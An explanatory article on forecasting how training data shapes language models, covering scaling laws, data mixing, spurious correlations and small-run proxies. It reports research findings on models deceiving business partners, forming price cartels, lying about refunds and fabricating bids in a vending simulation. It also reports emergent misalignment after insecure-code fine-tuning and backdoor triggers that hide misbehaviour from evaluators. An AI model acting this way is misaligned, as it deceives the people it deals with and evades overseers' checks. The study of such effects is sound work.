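# Predicting how training data will change a model, and finding the spurious correlations it learns

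## What is predicted, and when a correlation is spurious

Predicting how training data will change a large language model means estimating, before training, how well the model will perform and how it will behave. This is useful because training is expensive and a dataset built to teach one thing often teaches others. For example, programming exercises written in a formal style can teach a model to program, but they can also teach it to reply with code whenever a question sounds formal. A correlation is spurious when a feature, such as formal style, accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the rule the developer intended to teach.

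Researchers have studied spurious correlations in image and text classifiers for many years. Work on broader changes in a language model's behavior is much newer, and much of it responds to an experiment first circulated in February 2025.

### Training stages and activations

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

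Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this procedure to a very large, varied body of text. The AI company Anthropic pretrained its model Claude Opus 4.8 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with the responses they want and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks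 and an automatic grader scores the attempts.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads or writes. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, they change with every input. Each layer produces a long list of activations for each token, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some forecasting methods look for directions in that space, such as one that separates flattering responses from candid ones.

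### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. The prompts were requests for ordinary programming help, with no mention of security. Each response consisted only of code with a security vulnerability. As the researchers expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding tasks, which the original model rarely did.

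They then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, asserting that AIs should enslave humans, recommending illegal acts or praising Nazi ideology. The original model gave none. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly flawed data, though they dispute what exactly it is.

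Three controls narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code in an otherwise very similar way did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did what harmful users asked but showed no comparable misalignment elsewhere, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused explicit harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed only the prompts, so that the user openly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues infer that the intent a reader would attribute to the assistant matters, and not only the content of its messages. The result fits that hypothesis well but does not show how the model represents intent.

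### Four inputs to a forecast

A forecast in this field has four inputs: the starting model *M*, the dataset *D*, the training recipe *R* (how many steps, how large each adjustment) and the behaviour measured, *B*. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, give the measured quantity a precise form. A behaviour comes with a written rubric and a set of test prompts $P_B$. A judge, itself a language model, gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a score $J_B(x,y)$ between 0 and 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. The elicitation score is the average:

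$$E_B(M_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_B,\;y\sim M_D(x)}\,[J_B(x,y)]$$

Here $M_D$ is the model after training on *D*. Ye and colleagues hold the recipe fixed. Where it varies, the trained model needs a second index, and the change to forecast is

$$\Delta = E_B(M_{D,R})-E_B(M)$$

The subtracted term is the base rate, the model's score before training on *D*. A figure such as 20% means little without it. The insecure-code result was striking because GPT-4o's base rate was zero. When *B* lies outside the subject matter of *D*, the change is a side effect. For example, praise of Nazi ideology is a side effect of training on insecure code, but insecure code in reply to a coding request is not. Side effects can also come from data with almost no visible subject matter. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model became misaligned after training on number sequences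 generated by a misaligned model.

In the insecure-code experiment, the result depended on both the starting model and the dataset. Using GPT-4.1 as the starting model raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to about 50%, and the rate was lower in the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A small edit to the dataset, which made the user explicitly ask for vulnerable code, removed the effect.

The evidence for the recipe's effect comes from Betley and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, after every ten training steps. At first, models trained on secure and insecure code shifted in similar ways on the misalignment measures. They diverged only after about 40 steps, when the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in the insecure-code models and levelled off or fell in the secure-code models. A forecaster who expected a large difference after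 20 steps would have been wrong, even though the model and data were the same as later in training.

The result also depended on the answer format the prompt requested. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers to the same eight questions when asked to answer in a Python string or a JSON record, both common programming formats. The Python format even produced misaligned answers from models that had given none to the plain questions. A prediction of how misaligned a dataset will make a model therefore has to specify the test prompts.

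### Predicting, auditing and attributing

Before training begins, a forecaster uses the dataset and the starting model to predict how the trained model will behave. Auditors search a trained model for unwanted behaviour, sometimes without access to the training data. Attribution is the search for the training examples that produced a known behaviour.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) audit models with SURF, a program that generates prompts until it finds misplaced behaviour. They use a separate program, TURF, to match that behaviour to patterns in the training data. Because a match alone is only a correlation, they then retrain models with different amounts of the suspected data. Success at tracing a known behaviour, such as lying, to its source in the data is weak evidence of an ability to predict, because a forecaster has to pick that behaviour out of all the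 ones the data might have produced.

Anthropic discovered a side effect of Claude Opus 4.7's training only afterwards. The company had trained the model in business skills and in robustness against other AI agents that try to cheat it. The system card for the model's successor, Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and that Anthropic removed it for the new model.

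The report appears in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the "Max" effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the lower "High" setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Anthropic attributes Opus 4.8's poorer results to weaker bargaining and greater susceptibility to scams. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company that runs the simulation, reports that Opus 4.7 was among several Claude models that formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 showed only the price-fixing, and less often. It also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high.

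Ye and colleagues cite the case as a "business skill dataset" with a surprising side effect. Anthropic is less specific, saying that "training" and "training environments" "contributed", without saying how much. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 also differ in other ways, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. Andon Labs had also seen deceptive conduct in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and it came back in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while earning a record mean balance of $11,182. The business training was probably one of several causes of dishonesty.

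Removing data also has its own effects. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi strongly suspects that the same removal made the new model easier to hijack through instructions hidden in the material it reads. This is his inference, not Anthropic's, but it is plausible because the discarded training dealt with adversaries.

### Spurious correlations

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset holds 1,000 prompts, of which 100 use formal wording. The responses divide as follows.

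| Wording of the prompt | Response with code | Response without code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All prompts | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The responses to 90% of the formal prompts contain code, compared with 10% for the other prompts and 18% overall, so formal wording and code are strongly correlated. Whether the correlation is spurious depends on why the responses contain code, which the table doesn't show.

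*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) offers a formal definition. Every example has invariant features $x_{inv}$, which determine the correct label, and spurious features $x_{sp}$, which do not. Both go into the input, but only the invariant features go into the label:

$$x=\Phi_X(x_{inv},x_{sp}),\qquad y=\Phi_Y(x_{inv})$$

A feature is spurious if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would not change the correct answer. It can still predict the label in the training data if it tends to occur alongside the invariant features. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which correlate because both depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not make the night any lighter, so the correlation is spurious in this sense. But it is not accidental, and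 because it is stable, someone could use it to make good guesses.

Suppose the intended rule in the toy dataset is "write code when the user asks for a program", and exactly 180 of the 1,000 prompts ask for one. All 180 responses to those prompts contain code, however the prompts are worded, and none of the other 820 responses do. The correlation between formality and code therefore disappears once we hold constant whether the user asked for a program. A model might still learn a different rule: write code when the user asks for a program *or* writes formally. That rule gives the right kind of response on 990 of the 1,000 examples, failing only on the ten formal prompts whose responses contain no code. A model that followed it would write code when formally asked for a letter of condolence, but would still score 99% on new prompts from the same mixture.

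More examples of the same kind would help a model fit the intended rule, but would not show which rule the developer intended. If the formal prompts came from an engineering firm that wants code in reply to anything in its house style, and the ten exceptions were clerical errors, the table would be identical, but formality would be part of the intended rule. The two situations differ in which answers the developer would accept as correct if someone rewrote a prompt in another tone, and the dataset contains no rewritten prompts.

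Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a small artificial grammar to show that a feature can correlate with a label even though changing the feature would not change the label, and that a feature that does affect the label can show no correlation with it. Almost every individual feature of a text correlates with the label to some degree, so he concludes that identifying the correlations that threaten reliability requires knowledge of the subject. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, the resulting errors occur when an attribute that usually accompanies one label appears with another, as formality does in the ten exceptions.

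### Shortcut learning

The survey's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Machine-learning researchers had already met the same problem under several names, including "dataset bias" and "covariate shift". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought these cases together and defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions.

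Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller) and judging by position. Shape is the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures indicates that. All three rules also work on test pictures with the same arrangement, so those pictures can't reveal which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

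The same thing happens with real data. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not reliably fix the problem, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

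With language models, the intended rule is often even vaguer. Murray and colleagues point out that "pneumonia" has a medical definition, whereas post-training data give examples of a behaviour without specifying exactly which situations call for it. Their real counterpart to the toy case involves Tülu 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, which published all of the model's training data. Tülu 3 tends to produce unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those occurrences come from a single coding dataset.

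### Answers, habits and traits

A forecast that "the model will write unrequested code" could describe a narrow change or a broad one. The narrowest is a change to a single answer, such as the model now replying with a script to one formal question about museum opening hours. A broader change is a habit on similar prompts, such as replying with scripts to formal prompts in general. Broader still is a trait, a disposition that shows across many unrelated prompts. For example, a sycophantic model might flatter users about their poems, business plans and medical theories.

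Each step up requires a different test. To check whether the failures they had found depended on the exact wording of the prompts, Murray and colleagues reworded each prompt 20 times and drew 100 responses to every version. The failure rate dropped only slightly. This is good evidence of habits, but it cannot establish a trait because the rewordings kept the substance of each prompt.

Betley and colleagues come closer to one, because their eight questions have nothing to do with code, and the insecure-code models also did worse than the controls on separate tests of truthfulness and of ethical conduct in text-based games. But in other experiments of theirs, the misbehavior depended on the prompt. In one, they trained models on number sequences generated by a GPT-4o that they had told to be evil, and left that instruction out of the training data. The resulting misalignment was strongest when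 they put the test questions in the format of the training examples. They also found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so an evaluator who never used the trigger would record no change.

Models can also behave well for different reasons. Andon Labs observed that when Opus 4.8 declined to collude in the vending simulation, its written reasoning tended to mention rules and possible penalties, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. Two models could behave equally well on that benchmark and still act differently in a business where nobody was checking.

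## Forecasting benchmark performance from small runs

Developers usually choose a pretraining dataset based on how well they expect a model trained on it to perform. Training a full-size model on every candidate dataset would cost too much, so they do proxy runs, in which they train a small model on each dataset, and compare the results. They often compare the models on benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Benchmark scores measure downstream performance, or how well a model does on tasks other than next-token prediction, its training objective.

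The simplest method is to train one small model per dataset, all of the same size, and choose the dataset whose model scores highest. A developer can also train models of several sizes on each dataset, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size of the planned model. This second method predicts scores as well as a ranking, and it can identify a dataset that does worse than the others in small models but better in large ones. However, it requires more runs, and small errors in their results grow the further the curve extends.

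### From size to loss to accuracy

Curve-fitting methods usually predict loss, the quantity that training reduces, and then convert it to accuracy. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token before seeing it, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

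Loss tends to fall smoothly as models and datasets grow. The standard formula, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of training tokens, rather than the dataset itself. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict every next word. The other two terms are the added loss from limited model size and limited data. If *a* is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times as large halves the middle term. The developer estimates the five constants from small runs and then plugs in the *N* and *D* of the planned model.

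Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained every model on about 100 tokens per weight. Since *N* and *D* then rise together, they could replace both with *C*, the total amount of computation (roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations), and fit the shorter formula $L = E + A/C^{\alpha}$. Their next step converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. Written so that its constants are positive, it is

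$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = g + \frac{h}{1+e^{\,s(L-L_0)}}$$

where *g* is the score from guessing, *g* + *h* is the highest score the curve can reach, $L_0$ is the loss at which accuracy changes fastest, and *s* sets how steep the change is.

Suppose a benchmark offers four answers to each question, so that *g* is 0.25, and that *h* is 0.6, $L_0$ is 2.6 and *s* is 10. Accuracy rises only from 25.1% to 26.1% as the loss falls from 3.2 to 3.0, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but it rises from 41% to 69% as the loss falls from 2.7 to 2.5. A developer whose small models all have losses above 3.0 would see an almost flat line, with little sign of where the steep part begins.

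### Data-mixing laws

Pretraining data usually come from several sources, such as web pages, books and code, and the developer has to decide how much of each to use. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed a formula for the effect of the proportions when the model's size and the amount of training stay fixed:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,r_j\Big)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on text from source *i*, and $r_j$ is the share of the training data that comes from source *j*. The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove. Training on source *j* lowers the loss on source *i* if $t_{ij}$ is negative and raises it if $t_{ij}$ is positive.

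With two sources, the shares add up to 1, so one share describes the mixture. In this example, a developer trains three small models on code and web text and measures their loss on each source. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.80 | 3.10 | 2.45 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 3.20 | 2.30 |
| 62.5% (predicted) | 1.28 | 3.28 | 2.28 |
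| 75% | 1.20 | 3.40 | 2.30 |

In the measured rows, the loss on code is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 above a floor of 1.0, halving with every extra 25 points of code. The loss on web text does the same in the other direction, above a floor of 3.0. With *r* as the share of code, the fitted laws are

$$L_{code}=1.0+1.6\,e^{-2.77r},\qquad L_{web}=3.0+0.8\,e^{-2.77(1-r)}$$

The average of the two is lowest at *r* = 0.625, a mixture the developer never tried. That answer depends on weighting code and web text equally. If web text made up 80% of the material the model had to predict, the best share of code would fall to 37.5%.

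Ye, Liu and colleagues found the exponential pattern by training models of 70 million and 160 million weights on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text. They then trained on 32 mixtures of three sources, fitted the law to 24 of them and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was about 0.037 on code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web text. Guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10. The law is accurate partly because shares always lie between 0 and 1, so a new mixture usually falls among those already tried. But an error of 0.037 is still nearly twice the gain of 0.02 in the toy example.

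Forecasting for a larger model requires extrapolating beyond the cases tried. To choose a mixture for a billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained models of 70 to 410 million weights on 20 mixtures, using 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss to more training and then to a larger model, and fitted the mixing law to these predictions. The mixture they chose reached the default mixture's final loss after 73% of the training steps. They estimate that the default would have needed 48% more steps to match the chosen mixture's final loss.

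They extended each curve separately because the ranking of mixtures can change with model size and the amount of training. The RegMix method skips this step. It assumes that mixtures keep roughly the same ranking at every scale, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). The assumption held up well in one test in *RegMix*, where the mixture chosen from tiny runs produced the best of 64 models a thousand times larger. But results across mixing methods have been inconsistent, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced in *Aioli* to inaccurate estimates of the constants in each method's law.

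More recent laws are meant to account for model size directly. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) describes a law in which the effect of the mixture depends on model size, and a formula that converts loss into benchmark accuracy. Models trained on its mixtures scored higher than those trained on mixtures from earlier methods, at sizes up to 55 billion weights, of which about 1.2 billion are active at a time. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), mixtures chosen with another new law gave lower loss than those chosen with the exponential law or RegMix in all four settings tested.

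### Small and large models compared

All of these methods depend on a dataset having similar effects on small and large models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this with ten training datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers, and four from automatic data-selection methods. The researchers trained models of 40 to 760 million weights on each dataset and measured each model's loss on six test sets.

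They then compared the losses of models with 57 million weights with those of the largest models, which used 175 times as much computation. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the large models' losses that a straight-line fit on the small models' losses accounts for. R² was 0.99 on web text from the C4 dataset and on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. It was 0.97 on two other test sets and 0.89 on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, but only 0.65 on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. With the smallest models, which used 1/370 as much computation as the largest, the relationship was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

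The small models were often useful even when they could not do the task. On HellaSwag and another commonsense test, some were no more accurate than guessing, yet their losses still closely tracked those of the large models. A model may give the right answer a probability of 5% after training on one dataset and 15% after another, and get the question wrong both times. Its loss would be lower with the second dataset even though its accuracy would be the same.

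These correlations don't show how often a developer would choose the right dataset. The ten datasets differ widely, and it is easier to predict that Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers will have different effects than to rank two slightly different filters for web pages. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared losses with losses, so a developer who cares about accuracy still has to convert loss to accuracy.

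### How often small runs choose correctly

DataDecide addresses both problems. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, and three random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Many of the datasets were variants of one another that differed in how they were filtered, deduplicated or mixed. The main measure was average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

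For each pair of datasets *A* and *B*, the researchers checked whether the small runs picked the one that gave the better billion-weight model. With $y$ as the large model's actual score, $\hat{y}$ as the prediction and $\mathcal{P}$ as the set of all pairs, they defined decision accuracy as

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

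The term $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the prediction and the result agree and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin would give about 50%.

Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million weights put about 80% of the 300 pairs in the right order. Each small run took roughly 2% of the computation of a large one. Small runs are therefore useful for narrowing down a long list, but a one-in-five chance of error is high for a final choice between two datasets.

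Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight versions of the curve-fitting method, including the two-step forecast described above. For the same amount of computation, none led to better decisions than simply ranking the datasets at one size. Curves can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size cannot, but in these experiments that advantage did not make up for the extra runs and the errors in extending the curves.

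Results varied widely by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, very small runs were enough to rank the datasets. HellaSwag needed far more computation, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was close to unpredictable until the runs were nearly as large as the target. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer helped on several tasks. With that measure, dataset choices based on runs using 0.01% of the target computation were correct more than 80% of the time on some benchmarks, including two programming tests that were too hard for the small models to pass. The measure did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics tests.

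### Why accuracy forecasts fail

Ranking datasets is easier than predicting a score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks for which Samir Gadre and colleagues had published results in 2024. After a standard transformation of the loss, accuracy improved in a straight line on 18 tasks (39%). On the others, accuracy got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

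The 39% is the share of good fits to one type of curve in one collection of models and tasks. A curve can miss the final score by ten points and still rank two datasets correctly, so the figure doesn't mean that 61% of dataset choices would be wrong.

Forecasts can fail because small models score close to chance. On hard four-option questions, every small model may score about 25%, whichever dataset it was trained on. If a task takes five steps and a model must get them all right, its score may also stay near zero while it improves steadily on the individual steps, until it is good at all of them. Many S-shaped curves will fit these flat scores equally well but predict different points at which the scores start to rise.

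Noise can hide real differences between datasets, even in large models. Magnusson and colleagues found that changing only the random seed made the accuracy of billion-weight models vary, with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. If one dataset is truly better by 1 point and each score has that much normally distributed noise, comparing one run on each dataset would pick the worse one about 36% of the time. Benchmarks are more useful when the seed has little effect on scores or when datasets produce widely different scores.

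Dataset rankings can also reverse. The trends in DataDecide often crossed as models grew, although some of those crossings may have been noise. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the text used to measure loss can also reverse a ranking. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama dataset looked better than C4 when they plotted accuracy against loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they plotted the same models' accuracy against loss on computer code.

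Even the kind of trend can differ between experiments. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's models but improved smoothly in the DataDecide models, which used a different design and question format. BoolQ showed no trend in the DataDecide models, probably because their losses covered too narrow a range. Developers therefore need to check a fitted curve in their own setup before relying on it.

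### Training settings

DataDecide used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size, whereas developers normally adjust the settings to suit the dataset they have chosen. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, could reverse a comparison between datasets. A web dataset called DCLM beat a version with stricter removal of duplicates at the lower rate but lost to it at the higher rate.

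A simplified calculation for a single training step suggests why. If η is the learning rate, the change in loss on the validation data (text kept aside for testing) is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_{val} \approx -\eta\, g_{val}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{T}Hg$$

The vector *g* is the direction in which training on the dataset moves the weights, and $g_{val}$ is the direction that would most improve the validation loss. The first term is therefore large when the two directions align. The second term depends on *H*, the curvature of the loss, and describes how much the step overshoots. Because it contains η², it is negligible when the learning rate is tiny but can determine the ranking at ordinary rates.

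Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual, even though the resulting models perform poorly. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each one. The Spearman correlation between the small and large models' rankings of the datasets was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated. The largest models had 1 billion weights and were trained on each text only once, so the method remains untested on larger models and repeated data.

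The result affects how to interpret DataDecide's 80%, which describes how well small runs with preset settings predict large runs with preset settings. It does not measure how often small runs would pick the dataset that is best after tuning.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that tuning also determines whether the loss formula works in very small models, those with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried four combinations of settings at each size, they could not see the expected curve. The curve was clear with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. But even well-tuned curves diverged when they extended them far enough, because separate samples of runs gave very different estimates of *E*.

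The same researchers are optimistic about using small runs to compare model designs, but much less so about using them to compare datasets. Models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. This no longer holds when the data differs, since a model may lower its loss by learning chemistry from one dataset and the style of web forums from another. Loss on general text is therefore a weak guide for choosing between datasets, and a measure tied to the task itself is safer.

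Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, built such a measure from worked solutions. They give a model a solution written by an expert, or by a stronger model, and check at each token how well the model's own predictions match it. One measure, for example, records whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most likely choices. The score for a solution is a weighted average,

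$$\Phi=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

where $m_t$ is the measurement at token *t* and $w_t$ is its weight. The weights can emphasise rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain. Ten measurements and eight ways of weighting them give 80 possible scores.

A long solution contains hundreds of small tests, so a model that never reaches the final answer can still show progress. On DataDecide's 25 datasets, the method used models with 4 to 90 million weights and ranked the datasets as well as ordinary benchmark scores that took about 10,000 times as much computation. Patel and colleagues also used it to predict accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in computation, with about half the error of existing methods. The dataset rankings still concern billion-weight models trained with DataDecide's preset settings, so they don't resolve Wang and colleagues' objection.

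### Forecasting a fine-tuning run

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many abilities, and a bad dataset can make that model worse. Small models can still help choose the dataset. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven selections of training data on a model with 1.5 billion weights, then on one with 7 billion. The two rankings put 17 of the 21 pairs (81%) in the same order. Seven selections are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is close to DataDecide's.

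Another approach is to start training the intended model and stop early. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final score from 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, the variety of its vocabulary and the share of near-duplicates. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 steps, such as how quickly the loss falls and how much it fluctuates. A separate program, made up of many small decision trees, learns from past runs how these features relate to the final score.

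The researchers carried out more than 1,300 complete fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, varying both the dataset and the training settings. They used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The predictor was trained to forecast accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The table gives results on 370 runs held out of the predictor's training.

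| Forecast based on | Typical error (points) | Forecasts within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the early loss curve | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
| ProxyLM, which uses smaller models' scores | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 95.1% |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Dataset and trial-run features complement each other, since combining them gives less than half the error of using either alone. But only 50% of TuneAhead's forecasts were within 1 point, so it is more useful for spotting runs that will fail than for choosing between two good ones.

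A developer could use the forecasts to decide which runs to finish. If success means scoring at least 55%, TuneAhead would select 36.1% of the runs, save 58.4% of the computation and keep 94.5% of the successful runs. The forecasts are less useful for finding exceptional runs. Only 2.9% of runs reached 70%. At that threshold, TuneAhead selected 8.8% of runs and kept 84% of the successful ones, so about seven in ten of the selected runs would have fallen short.

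The predictor must be retrained for other models. Luo and colleagues trained new versions using 400 runs for Llama-3-8B and 450 for Qwen2-0.5B. Typical errors rose to 5.02 points for Llama and 3.75 for Qwen, and about three-quarters of forecasts were within 3 points. They attribute the larger errors to the smaller number of past runs. Collecting those runs may be worthwhile for a team that fine-tunes the same model hundreds of times, but a team planning a single run would need far more runs to build the predictor than it could save.

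TuneAhead can also estimate which features lowered a forecast. In one case it predicted a score of 21.2%, largely because the loss was unstable and the data contained many duplicates and outliers. The actual score was 20.2%. After the researchers lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser and cleaned the data, the score rose to 48.7%. They made these changes together, so the improvement does not show which of the suspected causes mattered.

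### When a better SFT score gives a worse final model

Many developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning, but the model that scores best after SFT is not always the best after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues studied this in mathematics in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025). They fine-tuned hundreds of models with different datasets and amounts of training, applied reinforcement learning and tested the results on seven benchmarks. In one set of Llama3-8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

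The score after SFT was sometimes a poor predictor of the score after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four passes through its SFT data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly during SFT, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but it led to a worse final model than training on a random selection. SFT also greatly improved Qwen3-4B's score before reinforcement learning, but the final score was lower than with reinforcement learning alone.

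Kang and colleagues propose two replacements for the SFT score. One is the loss on examples kept out of training. As a model repeats its data too many times, its benchmark score can continue to rise while this held-out loss also rises, a sign that it is memorising the examples. The other is Pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* are correct, the estimate for *k* attempts is

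$$\mathrm{Pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

with the average taken over all problems.

A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest would score 50% on a single attempt. A model that solves each problem 40% of the time would score only 40%, but over 64 attempts it would solve practically all of them, while the first model would still solve only half. The reinforcement learning method in this study can learn from a problem only when at least one attempt succeeds, so the second model has more room to improve.

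The table shows the Spearman correlation between the ranking each measure predicted and the actual ranking after reinforcement learning.

| What varied during SFT | Model | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
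| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss cannot rank different datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out examples and some are harder to predict than others. Pass@64 avoids this problem because every model answers the same questions, but generating so many long answers takes a lot of compute. The evidence covers only one reinforcement learning method and only mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is unknown whether Pass@64 would predict progress on tasks without a clear right answer.

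### What a benchmark score leaves out

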